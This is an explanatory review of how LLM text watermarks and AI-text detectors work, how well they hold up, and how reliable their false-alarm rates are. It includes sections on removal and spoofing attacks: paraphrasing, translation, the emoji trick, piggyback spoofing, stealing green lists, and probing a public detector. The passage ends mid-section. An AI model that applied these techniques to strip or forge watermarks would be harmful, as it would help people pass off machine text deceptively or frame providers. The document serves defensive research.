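# How well text watermarks and AI-text detectors withstand paraphrasing and spoofing

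## How text watermarks and AI-text detectors work, and how they are attacked

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the output of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Anyone with the secret key can later test a passage for the pattern and estimate the risk of a false alarm. Other AI-text detectors look for traces that machine writing has even without a watermark, so they need no key and also work, to some extent, on models whose owners don't add one.

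In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, described a watermark he had designed while on leave at OpenAI. He hoped it would hinder students who hand in essays written by a model, propagandists who flood blogs with comments, and people who imitate someone's style to incriminate that person. Nearly all the misuses he could think of depend on hiding the model's involvement, so the people behind them have a reason to attack the detector. In a removal attack, attackers edit or rewrite a model's text until the detector no longer flags it. In a spoofing attack, they produce text that the detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model. The difficulty of either attack depends on how the detector calculates its score.

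### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and a typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 100,000 of them. At each step the model uses the text so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The server then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

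The amount of choice in the draw varies from word to word. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson gave the example of "The ball rolls down the", after which the model puts more than 99% of the probability on "hill". In other places, a dozen continuations may be about equally good. Entropy measures this amount of choice. It is high where many tokens are plausible and low where one dominates. A watermark needs entropy, so no method can hide much of a signal in a list of the first 200 prime numbers, which has hardly any.

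### Three kinds of detector

*Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sorts detectors into trained classifiers, likelihood-based detectors and watermark detectors. Each scores a text and flags it when the score reaches a threshold.

A trained classifier is usually a neural network that has learned from labelled examples of human and machine writing. OpenAI's AI Text Classifier of 2023 was a language model fine-tuned to do this. Classifiers need only the text itself. However, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) write in *DetectGPT* that classifiers tend to overfit to the topics in their training data and must be retrained for each new language model. Aaronson said in the AXRP interview that any given classifier should get worse as language models improve, because the purpose of a language model is to predict what a person would write.

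Likelihood-based detectors use a language model's probabilities directly. DetectGPT, the best-known example, relies on a pattern that Mitchell and colleagues confirmed on several models. Text sampled from a model tends to sit near a local peak of that model's probability, so almost any small rewording makes it less probable, while rewording a human text may push the probability either way. DetectGPT masks random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, fills the gaps with a second model, T5, and repeats this to get up to 100 variants. It subtracts the average log probability of the variants from that of the original, divides by the spread of the variants' values, and compares the result with a threshold. On fake news articles from GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier method of its type. (AUROC is the chance that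 a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one; 0.5 is guessing.) DetectGPT works best with log probabilities from the model that wrote the text, which some providers do not release. Paraphrasing with another model can also move the text off its peak.

A watermark detector tests for a signal that the provider put in the text. This gives its results a much firmer statistical basis, but it can recognise only text from the provider's own models. A provider could also store everything its model writes and search that log for suspicious texts. Aaronson saw a privacy problem with this approach. People edit what they copy, so the search would have to match fragments, and the results can reveal what other customers have been writing.

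### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the watermark that much of the later work attacks or tries to improve. It acts on the logits, just before the model's server draws each token:

1. Take the preceding h tokens (h is the context width) and combine them with the secret key in a hash function. The result looks random, but the same tokens and the same key always give the same result.
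2. Use that result to seed a random number generator, and with it split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. Add a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. Apply the softmax as usual and draw the next token.

Adding δ to a green token's logit multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ = 2. If thousands of tokens were equally likely and γ were 0.25, the chance of a green token would rise from 25% to 71%. The effect is small when one token dominates, so a red token with a 99% chance of being chosen still has at least a 93% chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore preferred this "soft" rule to a simpler one that bans red tokens outright, which might prevent a model from following "Barack" with "Obama".

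Detection requires the key and the tokeniser, but no access to the model or to the prompt. The detector recomputes the green list at each position and counts how many tokens fall on it. A writer with no knowledge of the lists should hit green a fraction γ of the time, so a text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones. The score measures how far the count lies above that, in standard deviations:

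z = (green − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.25, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens would contain 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector finds 90, then z = 40 / 6.1, or about 6.5, and the probability that unwatermarked text would score so high (the p-value) is less than one in ten billion. If someone then rewrites the text and only 62 green tokens remain, the score falls to 2.0. About one unwatermarked text in forty would score that high by chance, so a careful detector would not flag it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which a text of this length passes with 75 green tokens. In theory, that threshold gives a false positive rate (the share of unwatermarked texts wrongly flagged) of 3 in 100,000. This figure assumes that tokens behave like independent draws. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez,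 Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) found that this assumption fails on real text and corrected the tests to account for it.

The method works well on unaltered output. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 texts of 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, using γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance. Of these texts, 98.4% scored above 4, while no human text did. Most of the texts it missed were low-entropy passages, such as near-copies of memorised text and templates full of dates and times.

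The formula can also be used to estimate how much rewriting is needed to evade detection. In the 200-token example with h = 1, each token's colour depends on the pair formed by that token and the one before it. About 45% of the pairs that survive the rewrite are green, as in the original, compared with 25% of new pairs. If a share f of the pairs survives and the length stays the same, the expected green count is 50 + 40f. The expected count is therefore 62 when 30% of the pairs survive, and the expected score drops to the threshold of 4 when about 39% are broken. Replacing a single token breaks two pairs, so about 40 replacements, well spread over the 200 tokens, would be enough to bring the expected score down to the threshold.

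Longer texts resist much better because the signal grows in proportion to T, while the noise grows only in proportion to its square root. For the version that bans red tokens, with γ = 0.5, Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a 1,000-token text and an attacker who knows every list. By changing 200 tokens, the attacker can create at most 400 red tokens. The remaining 600 green tokens still give a z of 6.3.

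A larger context width h makes the watermark easier to remove but its lists harder to learn. With h = 4, each replaced token disturbs five positions instead of the two it disturbs at h = 1, so about 16 replacements would have the same effect as 40. An attacker can learn the lists by counting which tokens tend to follow which contexts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that mapping every list this way takes a number of tokens equal to the vocabulary size raised to the power 1 + h. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens at h = 1, which is conceivable, and about 3 × 10²³ at h = 4, which is not. Learning partial lists takes fewer tokens and may be enough for an attack. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended an h of 2 or 3 for the plain scheme. They also gave a more elaborate rule that bases each list on the candidate token itself and one earlier token, so that a single edit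 does less damage to the watermark at later positions.

The watermarks described so far are in the choice of individual tokens. Other designs, such as SemStamp, put the watermark in the meaning of whole sentences, in the hope that it will survive paraphrasing.

### Aaronson's sampling watermark

Adding δ to the logits slightly changes the model's probabilities. Aaronson's method leaves them unchanged and replaces only the random draw that selects each token. For every candidate token, a function of the key and the preceding tokens produces a number r between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. The server then picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model assigns to that token.

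An improbable token has a large exponent 1/p, so its score is low unless its r is close to 1. Suppose the only candidates are A, with probability 0.8, and B, with probability 0.2. A's score is its r to the power 1.25, and B's is its r to the power 5. If A's r is 0.5, its score is 0.42, and B needs an r above 0.84 to win. In general, B wins when its r exceeds the fourth root of A's r. Since A's r is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, that fourth root averages 0.8, so B wins 20% of the time, as it would under ordinary sampling.

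Fernandez and colleagues prove the same result for a vocabulary of any size. The negative logarithm of a uniform random number is distributed like the wait for a bus that arrives at random at a rate of one per hour. Dividing it by a token's probability p changes the rate to p. The rule picks the token with the shortest wait. When the waits are independent, each token's chance of having the shortest one is proportional to its rate. The rates are the token probabilities, which add up to 1, so the rule picks each token with probability p.

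A detector with the key can recompute each chosen token's r value from the text alone, without the prompt or the probabilities, and add up ln(1/(1 − r)) over all positions. In ordinary text each term averages 1. In watermarked text the r values tend to be closer to 1, so the sum is higher. By a result in the same proof, a chosen token with probability 0.2 has an average r of 0.83, against 0.5 by chance, while a token that was nearly certain to be chosen carries almost no information. By Aaronson's own theorem, the number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of the average entropy and with the logarithm of the confidence required. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the length needed, while cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. A prototype by OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner gave a reasonable signal after a few hundred tokens.

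The argument that the watermark does not reduce text quality averages over the random numbers, but these are fixed once the key and the preceding tokens are fixed. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) shows that the green-list scheme and Aaronson's both maximize the expected score of the chosen token while staying within a set distance of the model's own probabilities. The green-list scheme limits that distance for every draw of the scores, while Aaronson's limits it only on average over the draws. The paper also proves that the best schemes with only an average limit are deterministic, so under a fixed key the same prompt always yields the same text, though individual answers keep their quality. Aaronson suggested mixing in some ordinary random draws, which restores variety but weakens the watermark. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he describes SynthID-Text,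 which Google DeepMind has built into Gemini, as extremely similar to his scheme.

### Removal, spoofing and what the attacker has

The sampling watermark survives light editing for the same reason the green list does. Its score is a sum over short runs of tokens, and most runs stay intact if someone deletes a few words or moves a paragraph. Aaronson conceded from the start that a paraphrase by another AI would defeat it. Asking the model for an essay in French and then machine-translating it would also work. Removing the watermark lets machine text pass as human, which defeats the detector's purpose, whether that is checking coursework or spotting a propaganda campaign.

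*SoK* (2025), a review of the field, identifies the model's provider as the party at risk from spoofing, since harmful text with a forged watermark would appear to come from its model. The host of AXRP gave the example of a rival company that builds an obnoxious chatbot and adds OpenAI's watermark to its output. A watermark's resistance to removal can also help a forger. If the watermark survives small edits, an attacker can change a few words to reverse a sentence's meaning, and the falsified text will still carry a genuine watermark. This is called piggyback spoofing. For people who only want to prove what a model told them, Aaronson proposed a simpler remedy, a permanent link to the conversation on the provider's site.

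Studies of these attacks differ a good deal in what they hand the attacker, and their results mean little without that information. The usual starting point comes from cryptography: the attacker knows how the scheme works but lacks the key. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025) adopts this assumption and adds that the attacker can query the watermarked model. ("Scrubbing" is another word for removal.)

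To remove a watermark, an attacker may need only one watermarked text and a way to rewrite it. Controlling the prompt can also be enough. In the "emoji attack", which Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe, the user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. The server used an emoji as the preceding token when it chose each green list, so after the deletion the detector computes different lists and the count of green tokens falls towards chance. With many watermarked samples, an attacker can also estimate which tokens the key makes more likely. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this stealing and treats it as a separate stage, because the stolen information can be used for both removal and spoofing. Some of the stealing methods it compares also require the original prompts, or token probabilities that the provider may not show.

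*Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (2025) distinguishes attackers who can query only the language model from those who can also query the detector a limited number of times. The second kind of attacker can edit a text, check whether it is still flagged, and try again. Shi and colleagues gave some of their attacks the detector's numerical score after each attempt, which shows whether an edit helped even when the text stays flagged. For this reason, Kirchenbauer and colleagues advise providers with a public detector to watch for users who submit many small variants of the same text.

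Most removal attacks also use another language model to rewrite the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues assume that this helper is much weaker than the watermarked model, reasoning that anyone with an equally strong unwatermarked model could have used it to write the text. That is a fair point, but rewriting a good draft is easier than producing one, so a weaker helper may be good enough. Shi and colleagues assume instead that the helper's output can be detected too, so a plain paraphrase would still be detectable.

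An attacker who holds the key can edit a text until its score drops, or forge a text that scores as high as they like. Aaronson considered publishing the key so that anyone could run the check without relying on OpenAI's servers, but that would also have let anyone carry out both attacks. He would have preferred a scheme with a private key for inserting the mark and a public one for checking it, but said in 2023 that he did not know how to build one.

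### How to read the results

At a given threshold, a detector has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of machine-generated texts it flags, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of human-written texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A detector that flags everything has a perfect TPR, so a TPR is meaningful only alongside the FPR at which it was measured. For uses such as plagiarism checks, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) suggests an FPR below 1% and a TPR above 90%.

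AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR as the threshold moves, so it summarizes all thresholds in one number. It shows little about performance at low FPRs, because the region where the FPR is below 1% makes up one hundredth of the total area and can change the AUROC by at most 0.01. For example, a detector that catches no machine texts until its FPR passes 1%, and all of them after that, has an AUROC of 0.99. A detector that catches 98% of machine texts with no false alarms, and the rest only gradually as the threshold falls, also has an AUROC of 0.99. The second detector would be excellent for a teacher, while the first would be useless. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023) warns against comparing detectors by AUROC near the top of the scale, where it can hide differences like this.

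Average accuracy can also hide how useful a detector is. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) describes two hypothetical detectors. The first identifies 1% of machine texts with certainty and guesses on the rest, while the second is right 50.5% of the time on all texts. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first ever gives anyone grounds to act.

*A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a detector that had an AUROC of 0.89 on one task but caught less than 20% of machine texts at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. If a university ran a detector with these error rates on 10,000 student essays and 1,000 machine-written ones, it would flag about 100 of the student essays and fewer than 200 of the machine-written ones. At least a third of the accusations would be false, and more than 800 machine-written essays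 would go undetected.

Even a TPR at a fixed FPR applies only to the kind of text tested. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested five detectors that use no watermark, at an FPR of 1%, on texts produced in different ways. The two best, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, caught 91.2% and 93.5%, respectively, of texts taken directly from a language model. They caught 78.3% and 83.0% of texts in which the same model had rewritten its own output, but only 30.8% and 15.1% of human texts that a model had rewritten. Whether a detector should flag rewritten human texts depends on the user's policy. A school that forbids machine drafting but allows machine polishing, for example, would be glad that most of them passed.

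## False alarms measured on human text: the Three Bricks study

At the usual threshold of z = 4, the green-list test should flag about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts. A few hundred texts cannot confirm a rate that low. A detector that raises no false alarms on 500 human texts could still have a false positive rate of 0.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), nearly 200 times the expected rate. Samples of about 500 were still the norm when Fernandez and colleagues wrote *Three Bricks* in 2023. The first of the paper's three parts, or bricks, measures false alarms on a much larger scale and corrects the tests. The second measures how much watermarks reduce the number of correct answers a model gives. The third covers detectors that use the model and watermarks that identify individual users.

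### A million tests per setting

Fernandez and colleagues took 100,000 texts from the multilingual Wikipedia, each 256 tokens long as counted by the tokeniser of Meta's LLaMA model. They ran the green-list detector (with γ = 0.25) and Aaronson's detector on every text with each of ten secret keys, which gave a million results for each method at each context width h. The texts contained no watermark, so every flag was a false alarm.

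With the z-test, both detectors raised far more false alarms than the theory predicted, especially at strict thresholds. If the test were valid, the p-values of unwatermarked texts would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 1% of them below 0.01, but they were not. A larger h brought the measured rates closer to the theoretical ones, but Three Bricks estimates that reliable p-values would require an h well above 8, which would make the watermark very easy to remove by editing.

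One cause is that the z-test relies on the normal distribution. If tokens behave like independent draws, the green count follows a binomial distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the normal curve when γ is below one half. With γ = 0.25, a text of 256 tokens has 64 green tokens on average by chance and needs at least 92 to score above 4. The probability of such a score is 3.2 in 100,000 under the normal distribution and 6.5 in 100,000 under the binomial. At z = 6, the binomial probability is about seven times the normal one. The distribution of Aaronson's sum is even more lopsided, and for a text of this length its true false alarm rate at z = 4 is 9.6 in 100,000, three times the nominal rate.

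The other cause is repetition, which can have a much larger effect. Whenever the same h + 1 tokens recur, the last of them has the same colour as before, but the z-test counts each recurrence as independent evidence. If every such combination occurs four times in a text, the text has only a quarter as many independent draws as the formula assumes, and the real standard deviation of the green count is twice the assumed one. A z of 4 is then only two real standard deviations above the mean, which about 2% of unwatermarked texts would reach.

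Ordinary reference text can be far worse than that. The paper's example is a Wikipedia entry on *Nesothrips*, a genus of small insects. Fernandez's doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), prints a more readable copy. Most of the entry is a bulleted list of species. Each line begins with the genus name, which the tokeniser splits into "N", "es", "oth", "ri" and "ps". With h = 2, the "ri" that follows "es" and "oth" has the same colour on every line. If it is green, every new species adds another green token. The entry's 256 tokens had a p-value of 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to about 130 green tokens, compared with 64 expected by chance. A detector using this p-value would attribute the list to the watermarked model with near certainty.

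### Exact tests and deduplicated scores

Fernandez and colleagues replaced the normal approximation with exact formulas. For the green list, the p-value of a count s in a text of T tokens is the binomial probability of s or more green tokens:

p = I_γ(s, T − s + 1)

Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which standard statistical software can evaluate. For Aaronson's scheme, each term ln(1/(1 − r)) from an unwatermarked text has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The sum of T independent terms has a gamma distribution, so a sum of s has the p-value

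p = Γ(T, s) / Γ(T)

where the numerator is the upper incomplete gamma function. These formulas brought the measured rates closer to the theoretical ones, but repetition still inflated them.

To deal with repetition, the paper compares two rules. One skips a token if the same h tokens came before an earlier token. The other skips it only if the whole sequence, the h tokens plus the token itself, has appeared before. The second rule keeps more of the text, because different tokens after the same context still provide separate evidence, so the detector finds more watermarked texts. It also works at h = 0, where there is no context and the first rule would leave almost nothing to count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the second rule in their original paper but did not test its effect or use it in their other experiments.

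With exact tests and the second rule, the measured false positive rates matched the theoretical ones at every width except h = 0, where they remained slightly too high. This is probably because at h = 0 each key uses the same green list for every text. Ten keys therefore give only ten lists, and a key that happens to put many common words on its list raises the score of almost any text.

The agreement is good evidence that the repair works on average over keys, down to a rate of about 10⁻⁵. The paper concludes that the repaired tests hold even below one in a million, but the evidence is weaker there. A million tests should produce ten false alarms at a threshold of 10⁻⁵ but only one at 10⁻⁶, and the tests use the same 100,000 texts with each key.

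### Repetition and the choice of key in later work

Later studies confirm that discarding repeats matters and explain why detectors lose so little by it. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision*, divided a text into the smallest groups of tokens that can count as independent of each other. In Aaronson's scheme, such a group is all occurrences of the same token after the same context. They all have the same r, so a repeat adds no new measurement. The best worst-case scoring rules that Cai and colleagues derived use each distinct r once, with at most a weight for how often it occurs. In the inverse-transform watermark, different tokens after the same context remain statistically linked, so an optimal detector has to score them jointly.

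In the simulations, 15% to 20% of the data consisted of repeats, and detectors that counted them had a false positive rate of about 3% at a nominal 1%. On 2,000 human news texts, detectors that discarded repeats had false positive rates between 0.6% and 1.4% at the same nominal rate. Sampling error would produce about that much variation, but 2,000 texts are too few to test thresholds such as 10⁻⁵.

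The size of the problem also depends on the language. *ByteMark* (2026), which describes a watermark on bytes instead of tokens, reports scores for five human corpora under five keys. At z > 2, where the nominal rate is 2.28%, a detector that counted every repeat flagged 5.1% of the Chinese texts and 4.0% of the German ones. The standard deviation of the Chinese scores was 1.33 instead of 1. If those scores were normally distributed, a threshold of z = 4 would produce about 40 times the nominal number of false alarms, so the error can be much larger at a strict threshold than at a loose one.

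A more basic problem is that the exact tests treat the key as random, but a provider chooses one key and keeps it. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, point out that any fixed key favours some token sequences over others. If those sequences are common, the share of green tokens in human text might be 50.5% instead of 50%. This adds only 0.16 to z in a text of 250 tokens, but 3.2 in a text of 100,000 tokens, which is most of the way to the usual threshold. Deduplication cannot remove this bias, because it comes from different sequences rather than repeats of the same one.

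Three Bricks addressed this by screening keys. For each combination of tokeniser and method, it tried 50 keys on 100 unwatermarked texts of 800 characters, kept the key whose p-values were closest to uniform, and then checked that key on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. The Wikipedia check is more convincing than the screening, since the best of 50 keys on 100 short texts may have come first by luck.

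Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) made this concern a formal requirement in *AutoMark*. They had AI agents invent watermarks and needed an automatic way to reject designs that raise detection rates by flagging more human text. They illustrate the danger with a deliberately bad scheme. The key divides the vocabulary into 100 classes, and the detector flags any text whose last token is in the first class. Averaged over keys, the false positive rate is at most 1%. But if a provider draws a key that puts the full stop in that class, the detector flags most human writing.

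They therefore also require that, for any given population of human texts and any threshold α, the probability of drawing a key whose false positive rate exceeds α be at most some small β, such as 5%. By Markov's inequality, any test that is valid on average over keys meets this requirement if its p-values are divided by β. With β = 5%, the adjusted p-value falls below α only when the original is below α/20, so the average false positive rate over keys is at most α/20. No more than one key in 20 can then have a rate above α.

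The configurations of Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text that Gloaguen and colleagues tested failed the new check, so the robustness measured for those two was slightly inflated. Designs by GPT-6 Astra, one of the agents, provably met the condition, but their thresholds were stricter than necessary, which lowered detection. When the researchers relaxed these thresholds until the designs only just passed the empirical check, the detection rate on paraphrased text rose by 13 to 15 percentage points for the best designs.

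For someone accused because of a watermark, the relevant false-alarm rate is the deployed key's rate on the kind of text they write. *Three Bricks* pooled its results over ten keys, so the close match it found between theoretical and measured rates doesn't establish the rate for any single key. A provider can measure that rate by testing its own key on a large sample of human text in each language and format it expects to judge.

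### How context width affects resistance to edits

The corrected tests also allow a smaller context width h. Under the z-test, measured false-alarm rates matched the theoretical ones only when the context was very wide. With exact tests and deduplication, they match even at h = 1, and a watermark that uses a narrow context survives editing much better.

Each score depends on h + 1 consecutive tokens, so random edits that replace each token with 30% probability leave 0.7^(h+1) of these sequences intact, or only 4% at h = 8.

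Fernandez and colleagues tested such an attack. They gave the first 1,000 prompts of the Alpaca dataset to Guanaco-7B, a chat version of LLaMA, generated ten sets of watermarked answers, and flagged every text with a p-value below 10⁻⁵. The table shows the share detected at the strongest settings in the experiment, which were δ = 4 for the green list and a sampling temperature of 1.1 for Aaronson's scheme. (A higher temperature makes the model's choices more random and so leaves more room for the watermark.)

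| Context width h | Combinations left intact | Green list: before → after edits | Aaronson's scheme: before → after edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.70 → 0.39 | 0.51 → 0.10 |
| 1 | 49% | 0.88 → 0.58 | 0.77 → 0.36 |
| 4 | 17% | 0.88 → 0.14 | 0.80 → 0.18 |

The results for h = 1 and h = 4 follow the calculation. The green list is equally detectable at both widths before the edits, but afterwards the detection rate at h = 1 is four times that at h = 4. At h = 0 more combinations survive, yet the detector does worse than at h = 1 because it had less evidence to start with. Deduplication leaves only one score per distinct token at h = 0, so the detector scored about 100 tokens per text, compared with about 150 at the other two widths.

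Very narrow contexts also damage the writing, since the watermark keeps pushing the model towards the same sequences. With Aaronson's scheme at h = 0 and a temperature of 1.1, the answers became so repetitive that the paper calls them unusable. Of the three widths in the table, h = 1 therefore works best for both methods. However, this width also weakens security by making the lists easier to learn, an effect this experiment did not measure.

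The paper describes these edits as a simulated synonym attack, but the attack replaced tokens at random and used no paraphraser. Random replacements are spread throughout the text and break as many combinations as possible. A paraphraser may leave whole phrases untouched, which preserves some long combinations, and rewrite or reorder everything around them. The figures in the table are therefore not detection rates after paraphrasing.

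### What the watermark costs in correct answers

Earlier studies judged text quality by perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, or by similarity to unwatermarked output. Neither measure shows whether an answer is right. For the second brick, Fernandez and colleagues gave LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters six standard tests, two each on factual knowledge, mathematics and programming.

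Aaronson's scheme changed the average score by about a tenth of a point at h = 1 and h = 4. The green list lowered it by about 1.4 points on the smallest model, 1.2 on the middle one and 0.4 on the largest. The paper suggests that larger models tolerate small disturbances better because their original probabilities are better. Some individual scores fell by more than the average. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the largest model fell from 33.5% to 31.6%. The programming results vary too much to support any conclusion. On HumanEval, the largest model scored 20.1% without a watermark, 17.1% with the green list at h = 2 and 22.6% at h = 4.

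The green list in these tests was also weak, with δ = 1. In the detection experiment, the detector caught at most 2% of watermarked texts at that setting, with a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵, even before any edits. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and sampling methods. Still, the paper shows a small loss for a green list that would be hard to detect, and it does not measure the loss at δ = 3 or 4, where detection worked.

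Evidence from a newer model is more reassuring for Aaronson's approach. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) extended his scheme by switching at random between two keys, so the same prompt no longer always produces the same text. They tested Qwen3.5-27B on 12 benchmarks. At a temperature of 0.6, the average score was 70.6% both with and without the watermark. At 1.0, it was 69.1% with the watermark and 69.3% without. The HumanEval score fell by 3.7 points with the watermark at both temperatures, but every additional failure came from the same trivial error, using a type annotation without importing it. In a blind comparison of 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages, human judges preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the ordinary one 620 times, and the rest were ties.

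### Detectors that consult the model

The usual detectors ignore the model's probabilities, although these show which tokens could have carried a signal. The third brick asks how much a detector could gain by using them. For Aaronson's scheme, statistical theory gives the best possible test, which compares how likely each r is with and without the watermark. Apart from a constant, the score is

Σ (1/p − 1) ln r

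where p is the model's probability for the token. A token with p = 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, since the model would have chosen it almost regardless of r. A token with p = 0.2 gets a weight of 4.

On unaltered text this test produced extremely low p-values, but any attack raised them to the level of the ordinary test or higher, because the test gives improbable words large weights. If an editor inserts a word to which the model gave a probability of 0.001, that word gets a weight of 999, and since its r is random, it can add more noise than the rest of the text adds signal. An edit also changes the model's probabilities for the words that follow. The test has no simple formula for its p-value, only an upper bound, and it requires running the model on every text. When Fernandez and colleagues dropped the weights to avoid these problems, the test performed worse than Aaronson's original sum.

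Gloaguen and colleagues note in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* that the best detector that does not consult the model is also impractical, because finding it is computationally intractable. Schemes used in practice therefore add up token scores instead.

Later detectors use the model more cautiously. Cai and colleagues gave the model the text without the original prompt and used it only to estimate roughly how much choice there was at each step. This beat earlier scoring rules on unedited output. TextSeal weights each token between 0.1 and 1 according to the entropy at that point, so no single token can dominate the score. Estimating the entropy with a compressed 0.8-billion-parameter model improved the median p-value on watermarked text from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 1.6 million, and the full 27-billion-parameter model improved it to about 1 in 160 million. The false positive rate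 stayed within its nominal limit on a million Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. Much of the benefit of using a model thus seems available without the fragile weights of the theoretically best test.

### Tracing a text to one of many users

A watermark can also carry a message, such as the number of the user who requested the text. The simplest way is to give each of M users a separate key, test a suspicious text with every key, and pick the one with the lowest p-value. Testing more keys raises the chance of a false alarm, so the lowest p-value, p, must be corrected to 1 − (1 − p)^M, which is close to M × p when that product is small. To keep the overall false positive rate at one in a million with 10,000 users, an individual key must reach a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰.

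Testing thousands of keys separately would be slow, so Fernandez and colleagues derive all of them from one list of random numbers. User 0 gets the list unshifted, user 1 gets it shifted circularly by one place, user 2 by two places, and so on. The number that token 7 has for user 3 is the number that token 10 has for user 0. At each position in the text, the detector generates the list once, shifts it according to the token there, and adds the shifted list to a running total. The first M entries of the total are the scores of the M users. The method can serve more users than there are tokens in the vocabulary if the list is long enough.

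The experiment simulated 1,000 users with 100 watermarked texts each, averaging 149 tokens, at h = 4. For larger groups, Fernandez and colleagues added users who had written nothing. The following shares of texts were both detected and traced to the right user at an overall false positive rate of 10⁻⁶:

| Number of users | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's scheme | 61% | 56% | 51% | 46% |
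| Green list (δ = 3) | 69% | 64% | 59% | 55% |

The paper states that the method identifies the source half the time among 100,000 users, but its table of results stops at 10,000. The thesis repeats both the statement and the table. Each tenfold increase in users lowers the identification rate by four or five percentage points, so if the trend continued, the rate at 100,000 would be about 50% for the green list and 41% for Aaronson's scheme. The claim is plausible for the green list, but the published figures don't demonstrate it.

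Fernandez and colleagues also report that, at this scale, the detector never named the wrong user after flagging a text. The strict threshold explains this, because an innocent user's key would have to produce an even lower p-value than the true user's key. However, all these texts were unedited, and random replacements did the most damage at a context width of 4.

False alarms remain a problem in later work on user identification. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that they can multiply when a scheme uses the same statistic to detect a watermark and to identify the user, especially with many users or short texts. It proposes separate marks for the two jobs. *CORE-BREW* (2026) protects the user's message with an error-correcting code and gives a formula for the false positive rate, but treats the formula as an idealisation because repeated tokens make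 parts of the message depend on one another. The scheme therefore still needs checks on real unwatermarked text.

The same correction for multiple tests applies when a detector searches one document for watermarked passages. A test of the whole document can miss a short watermarked passage surrounded by human text, while testing every possible passage creates many chances for a false match. TextSeal tests windows of selected lengths and adjusts the p-value for the number of windows. Sander and colleagues hid 400 watermarked tokens in Wikipedia text. The whole-document test no longer reached p = 0.01 once the document was about 4,000 tokens long, while the windowed search still gave p-values below 10⁻⁴ at 12,000. When they split the 400 tokens into pieces scattered through an 8,000-token document, the search still worked with up to three pieces. With five pieces of about 80 tokens each, the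 correction offset most of the signal.

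## Tests of word-level watermarks against standard paraphrasers

Replacing tokens at random, as in the Three Bricks experiment, ruins the text as well as the watermark, so someone who wants to hand in or publish the text will more likely use a paraphraser, a model that rewrites text while trying to keep its meaning. In the experiments below, researchers chose a rewriter and its settings in advance, applied it to watermarked text and ran the detector on the result. This measures the detection rate against one rewriter at one level of quality, not the worst case, because a real attacker may try several rewriters, run them repeatedly or keep whichever version gets the lowest detector score. A high detection rate in these tests therefore doesn't show that the watermark would survive other attacks, though a low rate is enough to show that an easy attack works.

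### DIPPER and repeated paraphrasing

Most paraphrasers available in early 2023 worked on single sentences and gave users little control over how much they changed. DIPPER, which Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, has neither limit. They trained it on foreign novels with more than one English translation, since two translations of the same paragraph are paraphrases of each other. They shuffled the sentences of one translation, measured how much its words and word order differed from the other's, and put both measurements at the start of the input. They then trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on 6.3 million such pairs to produce the other translation from this input. Users control the rewriting by setting the same two numbers, L for changes in wording and O for reordering. Setting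 L to 20 changes roughly 20% of the words.

Krishna and colleagues generated 300-token continuations of Wikipedia passages with the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT2-XL and paraphrased each one once. They set every detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate. The last column of the table shows the share of paraphrases whose automatic similarity score was above the average for pairs of human paraphrases.

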